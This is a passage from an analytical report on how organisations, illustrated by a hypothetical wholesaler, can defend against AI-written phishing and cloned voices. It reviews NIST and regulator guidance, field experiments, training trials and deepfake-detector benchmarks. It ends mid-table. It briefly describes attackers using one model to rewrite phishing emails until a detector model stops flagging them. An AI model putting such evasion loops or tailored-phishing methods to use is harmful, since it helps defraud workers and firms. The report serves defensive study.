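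An organisation can draw ideas from the draft, but it is not yet a settled standard. NIST's roadmap includes at least one more public draft before the final version, and Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible. The counts above and the line about mitigation remaining the same could therefore change. The CSF itself is final, so the wholesaler can use it without waiting for the profile.

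NIST is also working on incidents that involve AI. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which considered harm from misuse of AI as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, which could help any organisation under attack. It also plans to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. An organisation attacked with someone else's AI may be none of these, so it is unclear whether this part of the work will cover the wholesaler.

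### More specific advice on impersonation

Two documents from 2024 address situations closer to the bookkeeper's. In October 2024, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates many banks and insurers, sent the firms it supervises a letter called *Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence and Strategies to Combat Related Risks*. The letter explained how the department's existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI, including attackers' use of it for phishing and deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video). It created no new requirements.

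The department's advice on identity differs from NIST's. The department advised firms to avoid using text messages, voice or video to authenticate people, and to prefer methods that a deepfake cannot imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. An examiner could therefore ask a bank whether it still accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity. The department also wanted training to cover how employees should respond to unexpected requests for money transfers, including how to verify who is asking. This brings payment procedures into cybersecurity guidance.

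The other document is the *Guide for Preparing and Responding to Deepfake Events* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. It covers several kinds of impersonation, including fraudulent payment requests. OWASP emphasises following set procedures more than teaching employees to spot fakes, so it relies more on friction than the Thwart column does. The wholesaler could apply this at little cost, for example by requiring a call-back before changing any bank details.

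New York's letter is backed by a binding regulation, but only for the financial firms that the department supervises. OWASP's guide is voluntary and open to anyone, though a firm with no security staff may never hear of it. Still, the two documents show that guidance on external AI risk existed by the end of 2024 and that some of it contained suitable controls.

### A gap or a division of labour?

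One objection to the claim of a gap is that AI risk frameworks are right to leave out attackers' use of AI. Security teams already deal with phishing, fraudulent calls and software flaws, and they have the tools, contacts and budgets for it. If an AI governance team took on the same threats whenever an attacker used AI, the two teams' work would overlap, and they would have to decide who handles each phishing email, usually without knowing whether a model wrote it.

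The documents in this section support much of this. The CSF covers threats of any origin, the New York regulator used its existing cybersecurity rules, and most entries in the Thwart column point to standard practice. NIST also has guidance on how to report such risks to an organisation's leaders. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of that guidance, recommends using registers of technology risks as input to the risk profile of the whole enterprise. The risk from cloned voices could be reported to the board this way even if no AI framework included it.

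A possible reply is that a control can still be the right kind even when the assumptions behind it, such as how often attacks happen, are outdated. Suppose that a firm's checks stop 98% of attempts at payment fraud. With five attempts a year, the firm should expect 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successful frauds, but with fifty it should expect 50 × 0.02 = 1, so its expected losses are ten times as large even though the checks are just as effective.

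Other assumptions concern speed and identity. Megas and colleagues themselves give speed, scale and ease among the features that set AI-enabled attacks apart, and these bear on some controls much more than others:

| Existing control | What it assumes | How attackers' AI could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on a call because the voice is familiar | Voices are hard to imitate | A short recording may be enough to clone one |
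| Telling staff to look for clumsy writing | Fraudulent messages contain mistakes | A model can write fluently in the recipient's language |
| Installing updates once a month | Attackers need weeks to build an exploit | They may need only hours |
| Blocking malware that matches known samples | Attackers reuse recognisable code | A model can generate new variants |
| Responding to incidents in office hours | Intrusions develop slowly | AI agents can carry out several stages of an attack on their own |
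| Accepting a risk because the firm is too small to target | Tailored attacks are expensive | Research and writing become cheap |

Controls that do not depend on these assumptions should hold up better. Calling back the number on file still reaches the real chief executive, however good the imitation. Physical security keys, limits on what each account can do, and backups that an intruder cannot reach should also hold up fairly well. Requiring a second approval is less certain to help, because the second person has to check the request independently rather than rely on the same phone call as the first.

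The reply shows only that some controls could be out of date, not that they are. Megas and colleagues also address part of this concern in the Thwart column, where they tell organisations to revisit their risk tolerance, fix flaws faster and update their incident plans. They are less convincing on identity. They say that mitigation remains the same, which is true when organisations verify identity with security keys but not when staff rely on recognising a voice. The New York regulator's advice is better suited to checks that rely on voice.

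The objection also assumes that the organisation has a security team. NIST told workshop participants that the profile assumes an organisation "already has a cybersecurity program in place", and the draft makes the same assumption. A large bank will easily meet this condition. For the wholesaler, "standard cybersecurity practices apply" may refer to practices it has never adopted. But adding controls to an AI risk framework would do little for such a firm, because a firm with no security programme is unlikely to have an AI governance programme either.

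On balance, the objection is right about where most of these controls belong. Copying phishing and patching controls into ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework would mostly create duplicates. But the objection doesn't show that any given firm has checked its old controls against the new attacks, particularly controls that belong to the finance department rather than to security. AI frameworks could help by adding one step, in which whoever keeps the AI inventory tells the people who run security and payments about threats from outsiders' AI. The wholesaler would then at least discuss these threats with its bookkeeper, even though its own inventory is empty.

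## Field experiments on AI-written phishing and its defences

Recent field experiments with mock phishing emails suggest that AI makes tailored messages cheap and fairly effective, and that ordinary staff training lowers click rates only slightly. They provide much less evidence on how often a click leads to a loss.

### Four kinds of email at one university

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security, 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested AI-written spear phishing on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They compared four kinds of email and sent each employee one.

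For the personalised AI emails, software searched the web for an employee's email address, and language models used the top results to build a profile and write a message, such as a conference invitation. The models were open-weight and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI provider could see how they were used. A senior security researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The generic AI email invited staff to a survey about communication at the university. The generic human-written email was a password-reset message adapted from a template in the university's earlier phishing exercises.

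| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Human, personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0%, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1% for four kinds of email. They say these are shares of delivered emails, which is true of the last three, but the 10.0% is a share of emails sent. The correct figure is 10.4%, so the reported rate slightly understates how effective the AI was.

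A bigger problem is that the personalised and generic emails mostly went to different kinds of employees. Personalised emails could only go to the 4,010 employees with some public information online, while about 86% of the generic emails went to employees with none. If people with an online presence are more likely to click on any email, part of the apparent effect of personalisation comes from differences between the recipients.

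Czybik and colleagues anticipated this and also sent generic emails to 600 employees about whom public information was available. Of these employees, 6.8% clicked on the generic AI email (18 of 264 delivered) and 4.9% on the generic human one (14 of 283). The click rate for AI-personalised emails was about 1.5 times the first rate and 2.1 times the second. The abstract says personalisation "almost triples the click rate", and the paper gives a factor of 2.74. That factor matches the rate for all personalised emails, including the hand-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails.

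The smaller comparison is fairer but less precise. By the statistical test that Czybik and colleagues used, the gap between the personalised AI emails and the generic human one is significant (p ≈ 0.003), but the gap between the personalised and generic AI emails is just short of significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p ≈ 0.06). Personalisation probably increases clicks, but by less than the headline result suggests. The emails also differed in topic, and some staff may have recognised the password-reset email because they had seen similar ones in earlier exercises.

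The university trains its staff regularly and told them in advance that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. But it also set its spam filter to let the messages through, so the rates measure only how people respond to emails that reach them. They also come from a single university, where an invitation from a stranger at another institution is normal. A bookkeeper at the plumbing wholesaler might ignore a conference invitation but open an invoice, so her click rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

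Unexpectedly, the employees with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised AI emails, compared with 12.7% for those with the least and 12.1% for those in between. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more and kept fewer concrete details in the email. They still advise organisations to limit unnecessary personal information online. Their data only weakly support trimming it, because a short profile was enough for an effective email. However, an attacker who finds nothing about someone cannot personalise an email to them.

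### AI against human experts

The human-written emails in Braunschweig got more than twice as many clicks as the personalised AI ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found no such gap in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people at and around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The click rates were 12% for a generic scam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

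Much of the disagreement could come from differences in how the human experts worked. In Braunschweig, the expert researched every target. Heiding and colleagues wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in the expert group, while their AI tailored each message to its recipient. Their AI therefore had to match a well-written group email, which is easier than matching emails researched for each target.

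In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link also mistakenly extended over the rest of the message instead of covering only a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake increased clicks, but they make the 54% click rate an unreliable benchmark for human experts.

The two studies also used different AI models. Heiding and colleagues used commercial models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put a lot of work into their prompts. Czybik and colleagues used much smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and deliberately avoided extensive tuning. When they informally tried ChatGPT with a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so an attacker today could probably get better results from AI than either study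 did.

Chance could account for the rest of the difference between the two studies. With about 25 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%, and the margin of error on the difference between the experts and the automated AI is about 28 percentage points either way. A human lead of 14 points, as in Braunschweig, would fit within that margin. So the two studies don't really contradict each other. Czybik and colleagues found a human advantage over small models, and Heiding and colleagues had too few participants to find or rule out an advantage of that size over larger models.

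Their overall click rates are even harder to compare. Heiding's volunteers had given the researchers their affiliation and field, and were expecting relevant emails from strangers. Even the generic scam email had a 12% click rate, about three times the rates for generic emails in Braunschweig. The Braunschweig figures are the better guide for an employer estimating what its own staff would do, because those recipients were ordinary employees at work.

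Cost may matter more than whether AI or a human expert writes the more effective email. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 personalised AI-written emails, or $0.03 each. With a click rate of 10%, each click cost about $0.30. Their expert needed seven minutes per email, so with a click rate of 24%, each click took almost half an hour of skilled work. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their automated emails cost about $0.04 each, while a fully manual one took 34 minutes of work. They also estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but this is much less certain, because they had to take the share of clicks that produce money from figures on legitimate online marketing.

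Security vendors publish more dramatic numbers. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Barracuda Networks, which sells email protection and so has an interest in the threat looking serious. According to the report, spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. If that is even roughly right, faster tailoring matters a lot, because the time it takes to tailor emails may have kept spear phishing so rare.

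### Filters and AI detectors

The click rates matter only if the emails get past spam filters. Czybik and colleagues tested their attacks against the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system, which flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. However, they don't explain how they ran the test, and they had put their sending server on the filter's whitelist for the main experiment. If the whitelist was still active, the test didn't measure the filter's ability to detect these emails. They also don't report how many ordinary phishing emails the system would have caught.

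Heiding and colleagues provide some independent support. No filter blocked any of their AI-written emails, even though they did not ask anyone to whitelist them, while filters did block several older phishing emails in a pilot. However, they sent only about 50 AI-written emails, in small batches and from domains they had prepared to look normal. A filter might do better against thousands of messages from one source. Czybik and colleagues make a similar point about their own campaign, in which a filter could have looked for the repeated sender names.

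Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the filtering. They gave two models the sender, subject and text of 381 emails, asked how suspicious each one was, and counted a score of at least 50 out of 100 as a detection:

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 15% | 100% |
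| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 2% to 50%, depending on the model that wrote them | 100% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

Claude's overall detection rate was 97.25%, and it missed only ten emails, all of them ordinary phishing messages. GPT-4o missed most of the AI-written phishing emails. An organisation that buys "AI detection" could therefore get a very good product or a nearly useless one, depending on the model behind it.

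The claim of "zero false positives" rests on only 18 legitimate emails. Even if Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 emails a week and 1% of them are phishing, a vendor's estimate that Heiding and colleagues cite. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about ten false alarms a week, roughly one for every real attack, and the contractor could probably cope. At 15%, it would raise about 150, and the staff would soon start ignoring them.

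The test also did not include an attacker trying to get past the detector. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which one model writes a phishing email, a second critiques it, and the first rewrites it until the second no longer flags it as suspicious. An attacker who could query the same detector the target uses might do this too. Still, Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with newer models costs $3 to $9, so even an imperfect detector could be worth having if its false positive rate is low on a firm's own mail.

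### What staff training adds

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile gives staff training high priority, and many employers already combine it with mock phishing. Typically, an employee who clicks on a mock email lands on a page explaining what they should have noticed. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this approach on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message, then followed them through eight months of mock attacks.

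Training helped a little, lowering the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points and the odds of a click by 9.5% compared with the control group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The choice of email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

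Part of the explanation is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the page, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. Employees completed the training in 24% of cases. Those who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others assigned to the same kind of training. It's unclear how much of that the exercise caused, because people who finish voluntary training may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a non-interactive page did no better afterwards, which is some evidence that the interactive format itself helped.

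The researchers also found that employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison was not randomised and had no untrained group, so it shows either that any benefit did not noticeably fade over the year or that there was none. The second seems more likely, because earlier studies found that people forget such lessons within months.

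A later trial at a US financial technology firm found no overall benefit from training. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned staff to a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training, and then sent one mock phishing email to each of the 12,511 who completed the study. The click rate was 10.5% for trained staff and 9.8% for untrained staff (p = 0.450). However, the untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most of its staff to do the training for compliance reasons. The 0.7-point difference therefore has a margin of error of almost three points. The data are compatible with a benefit of 1.7 points, as in San Diego, so they don't support a claim as strong as the paper's title.

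Rozema and Davis also rated the difficulty of each email on a NIST scale. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones, which had few visible flaws and fitted the recipient's work. Training looked more useful against the hard emails, where its estimated effect was nine to ten points more favourable than the baseline. However, this estimate depends on the few untrained employees who got a hard email, and training seemed to make people more likely to click on the easy ones. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it as evidence that training helps against AI-written phishing, which tends to be hard.

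Some forms of mock phishing may even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed records of 17 campaigns that a large research university ran between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one mock email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap arises because some people click more than others. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people learn that nothing bad happens when they click.

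This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because it depends on how well the statistical model separates habits from personality. Hydari and colleagues also cannot fully separate the effect of the training page from that of the click, since everyone who clicked saw the page. But the increase largely disappeared when the page encouraged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how such messages exploit emotions and mental shortcuts.

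None of these three studies tested training against personalised AI emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) did not test training either, but it reports that more personal detail in AI-written messages made people more inclined to click and less inclined to report. Participants were often suspicious of requests to check credentials or send documents, even in professional-looking messages. The paper recommends teaching staff that personal details do not prove a message is genuine, and training them to verify and report. This seems sensible, since a bookkeeper can check an unusual request even when the email contains no mistakes.

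*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) tested another defence, customised training, in a small pilot. Average quiz scores were 93 with customised training, 85 with a commercial course and 82 with no training. The customised group had only 18 people, and people taking a quiz are told to look for phishing, unlike people reading their email. The result is a reason to run a larger trial that measures clicks on phishing emails.

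### The chance that somebody clicks

An attacker may need only one employee to click to get into a network. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 recipients and the 4.1% click rate of the generic human-written email, this is 1 − 0.959⁵⁰, or about 88%. At the 10% click rate of the personalised AI emails, it is 99.5%.

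| Click rate | Example | At least one click among 3 | At least one click among 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8% | Least effective email in San Diego | 5% | 60% |
| 4.1% | Generic human email in Braunschweig | 12% | 88% |
| 8.3% | Personalised AI email, minus the San Diego training effect | 23% | 98.7% |
| 10.0% | Personalised AI email in Braunschweig | 27% | 99.5% |

Personalisation makes little difference to an attacker who can email 50 people and needs one click, because a generic email would usually be enough. It matters more for a small group, such as the wholesaler's three accounts staff, where it raises the chance of at least one click from 12% to 27%. Training barely changes the result for 50 people. The firm would need a click rate of about 0.1% to reduce that chance to 5%, far below the rate for even the least effective email in San Diego.

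The independence assumption probably exaggerates these chances, because an email that fools one person is more likely to fool colleagues who receive it too. Suppose that half of all campaigns use a weak email with a 2% click rate and the other half use a strong one with an 18% click rate. The average click rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one click among 50 people, averaged over both kinds of campaign, falls from 99.5% to 82%.

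Employees can also protect each other by reporting phishing emails. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 17 email templates received both clicks and reports, and for 9 of them the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. A quick security team could use that time to delete the other copies. This works best when everyone gets the same message. If AI writes a different one for each person, the team has to find the rest by the sender, the domain or some other shared feature, and Rozema and Davis say it is unclear how useful early reports would be against spear phishing.

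### Limiting what a click can do

Given these odds, a firm should plan for somebody to click, though a click is often only the first step. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of recipients clicked, and 3.0% entered their login details in the campaigns that asked for them. If 50 recipients act independently, a 3% rate still gives about a 78% chance that at least one enters their login details.

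Phishing-resistant login makes such a password much less useful. Anyone who has an ordinary password or a code sent by text message can use it, so a fake login page can collect it and pass it on to the real site. A physical security key or a passkey (a similar credential stored on a phone or computer) signs a request tied to the real site's address, so on a fake site it produces nothing the attacker can use to log in to the real one. A password manager gives similar but weaker protection. It fills in a password only on the correct site, but the user can still copy the password out by hand.

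Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a limited budget would probably gain more from technical measures like these than from training. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login, for all critical services. Neither team tested how well these measures work, because their experiments ended when a recipient clicked. Their case for phishing-resistant login therefore rests on how it works rather than on a comparison of staff with and without it. I find that case convincing for fake login pages, since the protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deception. How much it helps in practice will depend on details such as whether staff who lose their key can still log in with a password. Ho and colleagues also mention that such systems can be awkward to run and use.

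Phishing-resistant login does not stop an attachment from installing malware. To defend against this, Czybik and colleagues recommend opening risky files in an isolated environment, allowing only approved programs to run, limiting what each account can do, and dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely. They did not test these measures either.

The wholesaler could introduce security keys for its email and banking without much trouble, and they would probably protect it better than another phishing course. They would not protect it from the fraudulent "supplier" email, though, because the bookkeeper would log in to the real bank with her own key and send the money herself.

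## Laboratory tests of detecting cloned voices

A security key does not help when a request comes by phone in the chief executive's voice. The bookkeeper has to judge the voice herself or rely on software. In recent laboratory tests, people were at best moderately better than chance at telling good clones from real voices. The best software made almost no mistakes on clean recordings, but detectors do much worse on compressed or re-recorded audio and on kinds of fake speech they were not trained on.

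A familiar voice used to be fairly good evidence of who was calling, because few people can imitate a particular person well enough to hold a conversation. Voice-cloning software makes imitation much easier, because it can turn any text into speech with a person's pitch, accent and rhythm. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that a voice can therefore sound like someone without having come from them. People are much better at recognising the chief executive's voice than at recognising that a machine produced it.

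### How well people hear the difference

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both tasks. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners, who had to say whether both clips came from the same person. They did not tell the listeners that some voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices, so the listeners were not answering "same" to every pair.

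Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, when guessing would have given 50%.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners performed even closer to chance. In each of two experiments, 50 people heard 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 speakers. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human in the first experiment, and 72% and 70% in the second. The researchers removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all recordings, which probably made the task harder.

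Scores were somewhat higher in two other experiments. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with fake speech from 138 systems. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) played real and cloned clips of four newsreaders to 30 volunteers.

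| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes identified | Real voices identified | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second | 50 | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 30 | 63% | 70% | 67% |

The 71% in the online game is partly due to older technology. Players identified 75% of the fakes from one traditional type of system but only 61% of those from commercial services, the same share as in Barrington's experiment. The lower figure is more relevant because fraudsters can use the commercial services too.

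Müller and Choong also compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, but accuracy on real recordings had fallen from 73% to 64%, and they concluded that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. The drop could also have other causes, because the new game used at least some different real recordings and the quality of the fakes could have affected how people judged the real voices. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called the same 40 real recordings human 81% of the time in a test with generic AI voices, but 62% of the time in a test with clones. So better fakes may make people doubt the real clips in an experiment without making them more suspicious of everyday calls.

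Professional experience doesn't make detection reliable. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three examiners who routinely did forensic voice work in the Czech Republic. In English, the examiners detected 94% of sentences from a 2022 open-source cloning system but only 65% from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. In Czech, the language of their casework, the figures were 84% and 63%.

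The 63% combines very different results from two examiners. One recognised all 16 genuine Czech sentences but identified only 4 of the 16 ElevenLabs clones. The other identified all 16 clones but accepted only 5 of the 16 genuine sentences. An employee who judged voices like the first examiner would accept most cloned callers, and one who judged like the second would suspect most genuine callers.

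The first examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual forensic tools, including software that estimates how much more probable the evidence is if two recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones scored about 15 and 33, within the range of 3 to 388 for the genuine recordings. The examiner had been told to consider whether recordings were synthetic, but flagged neither clone. Two examiners are too few to show how often this happens, but it can happen because the software measures whether two voices match, and a good clone matches the speaker's real voice.

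Voice-verification systems, which some organisations use to identify callers, have the same weakness. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading model with a false acceptance rate of 0.01% in ordinary use, and found that voice clones made with three systems often got past it. This supports the New York regulator's advice to avoid relying on voice to authenticate people.

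There is little evidence that training helps people detect fake speech. In the online game, which told players the right answer after each clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, but many players had dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have been better from the start. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

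### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in most of these experiments knew that some of the voices were fake, and their only task was to listen for them. The bookkeeper would be busy with other work and might never have heard a cloned voice. Barrington and colleagues point out that people may pay less attention to the voice in real life and so be easier to fool. The laboratory scores therefore probably overstate how often an employee would notice a clone.

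Urgency would probably lower detection further, but the direct evidence is weak. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had people and AI voices read the openings of four scam calls, each in a calm and an urgent tone. Their 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, with "unsure" answers counted as wrong, so the score does not show that they did worse than chance. The most common answer was correct for two of the four calm AI clips and none of the four urgent ones. That hints at an effect of urgency, but four clips of each kind are very few, and an urgent recording puts no real pressure on the listener.

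Distraction may affect people's ability to detect cloned voices less than one might expect. Gohsen and colleagues had volunteers watch a stream of digits while they listened, and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with this distraction and 68% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the digit task is a much milder distraction than a boss demanding money before a deadline.

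Authority is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) showed some of their 47 listeners a label attributing a recording to a trusted source, and found no overall effect on accuracy. But a label on a screen has much less authority than an employer. Authority could also increase losses without affecting detection, because an employee may have doubts and pay anyway. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion.

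Knowing the speaker could make a cloned voice easier or harder to detect. Someone who knows the chief executive well has more to compare the voice with. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own and a friend's voice as less trustworthy than real recordings, or about the same, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy. However, trustworthiness ratings do not measure whether listeners recognise a voice as fake. In a study that Gohsen and colleagues review, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

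A phone line would probably make clones harder to detect, because it removes some of the detail in a voice and people expect calls to sound imperfect. A long conversation might help the listener. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. They suggest asking the caller open-ended questions, but did not test this in live calls. But a fraudster who speaks naturally and changes only the sound of their voice might still produce the hesitations that listeners associate with real people.

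### How software performs on clean and difficult audio

Detection software usually gives a recording a score and flags it as fake if the score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine recordings that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of fakes that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. To compare detectors, researchers often use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Random guessing would have an equal error rate of 50%.

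On clean recordings, the best detectors are far more accurate than people. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of a leaderboard run by Podonos, which tested 28 systems on 4,524 short English clips, half of them fake. Two models from Neural Defend, where all three authors work, tied for first place with three errors each. Their false-positive rate was 0.1% and their false-negative rate rounded to zero.

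Other products did much worse. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, while Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis. Nine of the 11 publicly downloadable models were right between 48% and 63% of the time. How much a detector helps therefore depends heavily on which one an organisation chooses.

Even the winning systems may not score as well on phone calls. Podonos ran a few of the commercial systems itself, including Hive and Reality Defender, but Neural Defend submitted its own models' answers. Podonos scored these against labels that it keeps private, and its October rules let a company see its result before deciding whether to publish it. The genuine clips came from three public collections, so developers may have trained their models on some of them. Podonos has also released versions of the clips that simulate phone lines, but it had published no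 results for them by the October release.

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Teams trained detectors on fake speech from 20 generators. The detectors were then tested on speech from 25 other generators, and on fakes played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. The score, Macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on real and fake speech. It is not the share of clips a detector gets right. The organisers' best detector scored 99.70 on the development data, which used the same generators as its training data, but 76.73 on the final test, where the winning team scored 90.71.

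New generators and new sources of genuine speech probably caused most of that fall. In another part of the challenge, Xie and colleagues left out the re-recorded and deliberately distorted speech, and the same type of detector still scored only 79.50 on speech. The comparison is imperfect because that detector had also trained on music and other sounds. Re-recording caused difficulties too. The top five systems missed an average of 17% of the fakes in one re-recorded set and 13% in the other. The rules barred teams from using outside data, so a company with a larger collection of fakes might do better.

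Results on audio from the internet are also weaker than the Podonos scores. According to figures collected in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the best of eight commercial detectors was 89% accurate on audio that circulated in 2024. Eleven academic detectors performed close to chance on social-media fakes in 14 languages, with equal error rates of 40% to 50%. Both commercial detectors and fakes have probably improved since 2024.

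Detectors perform poorly on new generators because they learn to recognise the traces that particular systems leave in speech, and a new system may leave different ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes detectors that fail on real-world fakes because they have learned the quirks of laboratory recordings too closely. It also notes that most detectors are designed for complete recordings, whereas a warning during a call has to come before the caller has finished.

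Phone networks and messaging apps compress audio by discarding details that people barely notice, but detectors may rely on some of those details. A simulated landline in the Podonos test keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any flaw outside that range disappears. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes a recurring problem in which detectors trained on clean audio lose accuracy after such processing.

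Some newer compression methods use a neural network to rebuild the speech at the receiving end. Many voice generators finish with the same step, so genuine speech can pick up traces that a detector associates with fakes. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that compression sharply reduced the performance of otherwise robust detectors. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that detection can fail badly even when the speech still sounds good, so the bookkeeper might not notice anything wrong with the line.

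### Why most alarms would be false

In the Podonos test, half the clips were fake. Fraudulent calls are much rarer than that, so even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that a phone company screens a million calls, of which 100 are frauds with cloned voices. Its detector catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest calls:

- Frauds caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
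- Honest calls flagged: 999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 19,998) ≈ 0.47%, or about 1 in 212

In general, if a share *p* of calls is fraudulent and the detector flags a share *s* of frauds and a share *f* of honest calls, the share of alarms that are real is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When fraud is rare, reducing *f* helps much more than catching the last few frauds. The share of alarms that are real also depends on which calls the company screens, as the last row of this table shows:

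| Illustrative case | False-positive rate | False alarms | Frauds caught | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 calls, 100 frauds | 2% | 19,998 | 95 | 0.5% |
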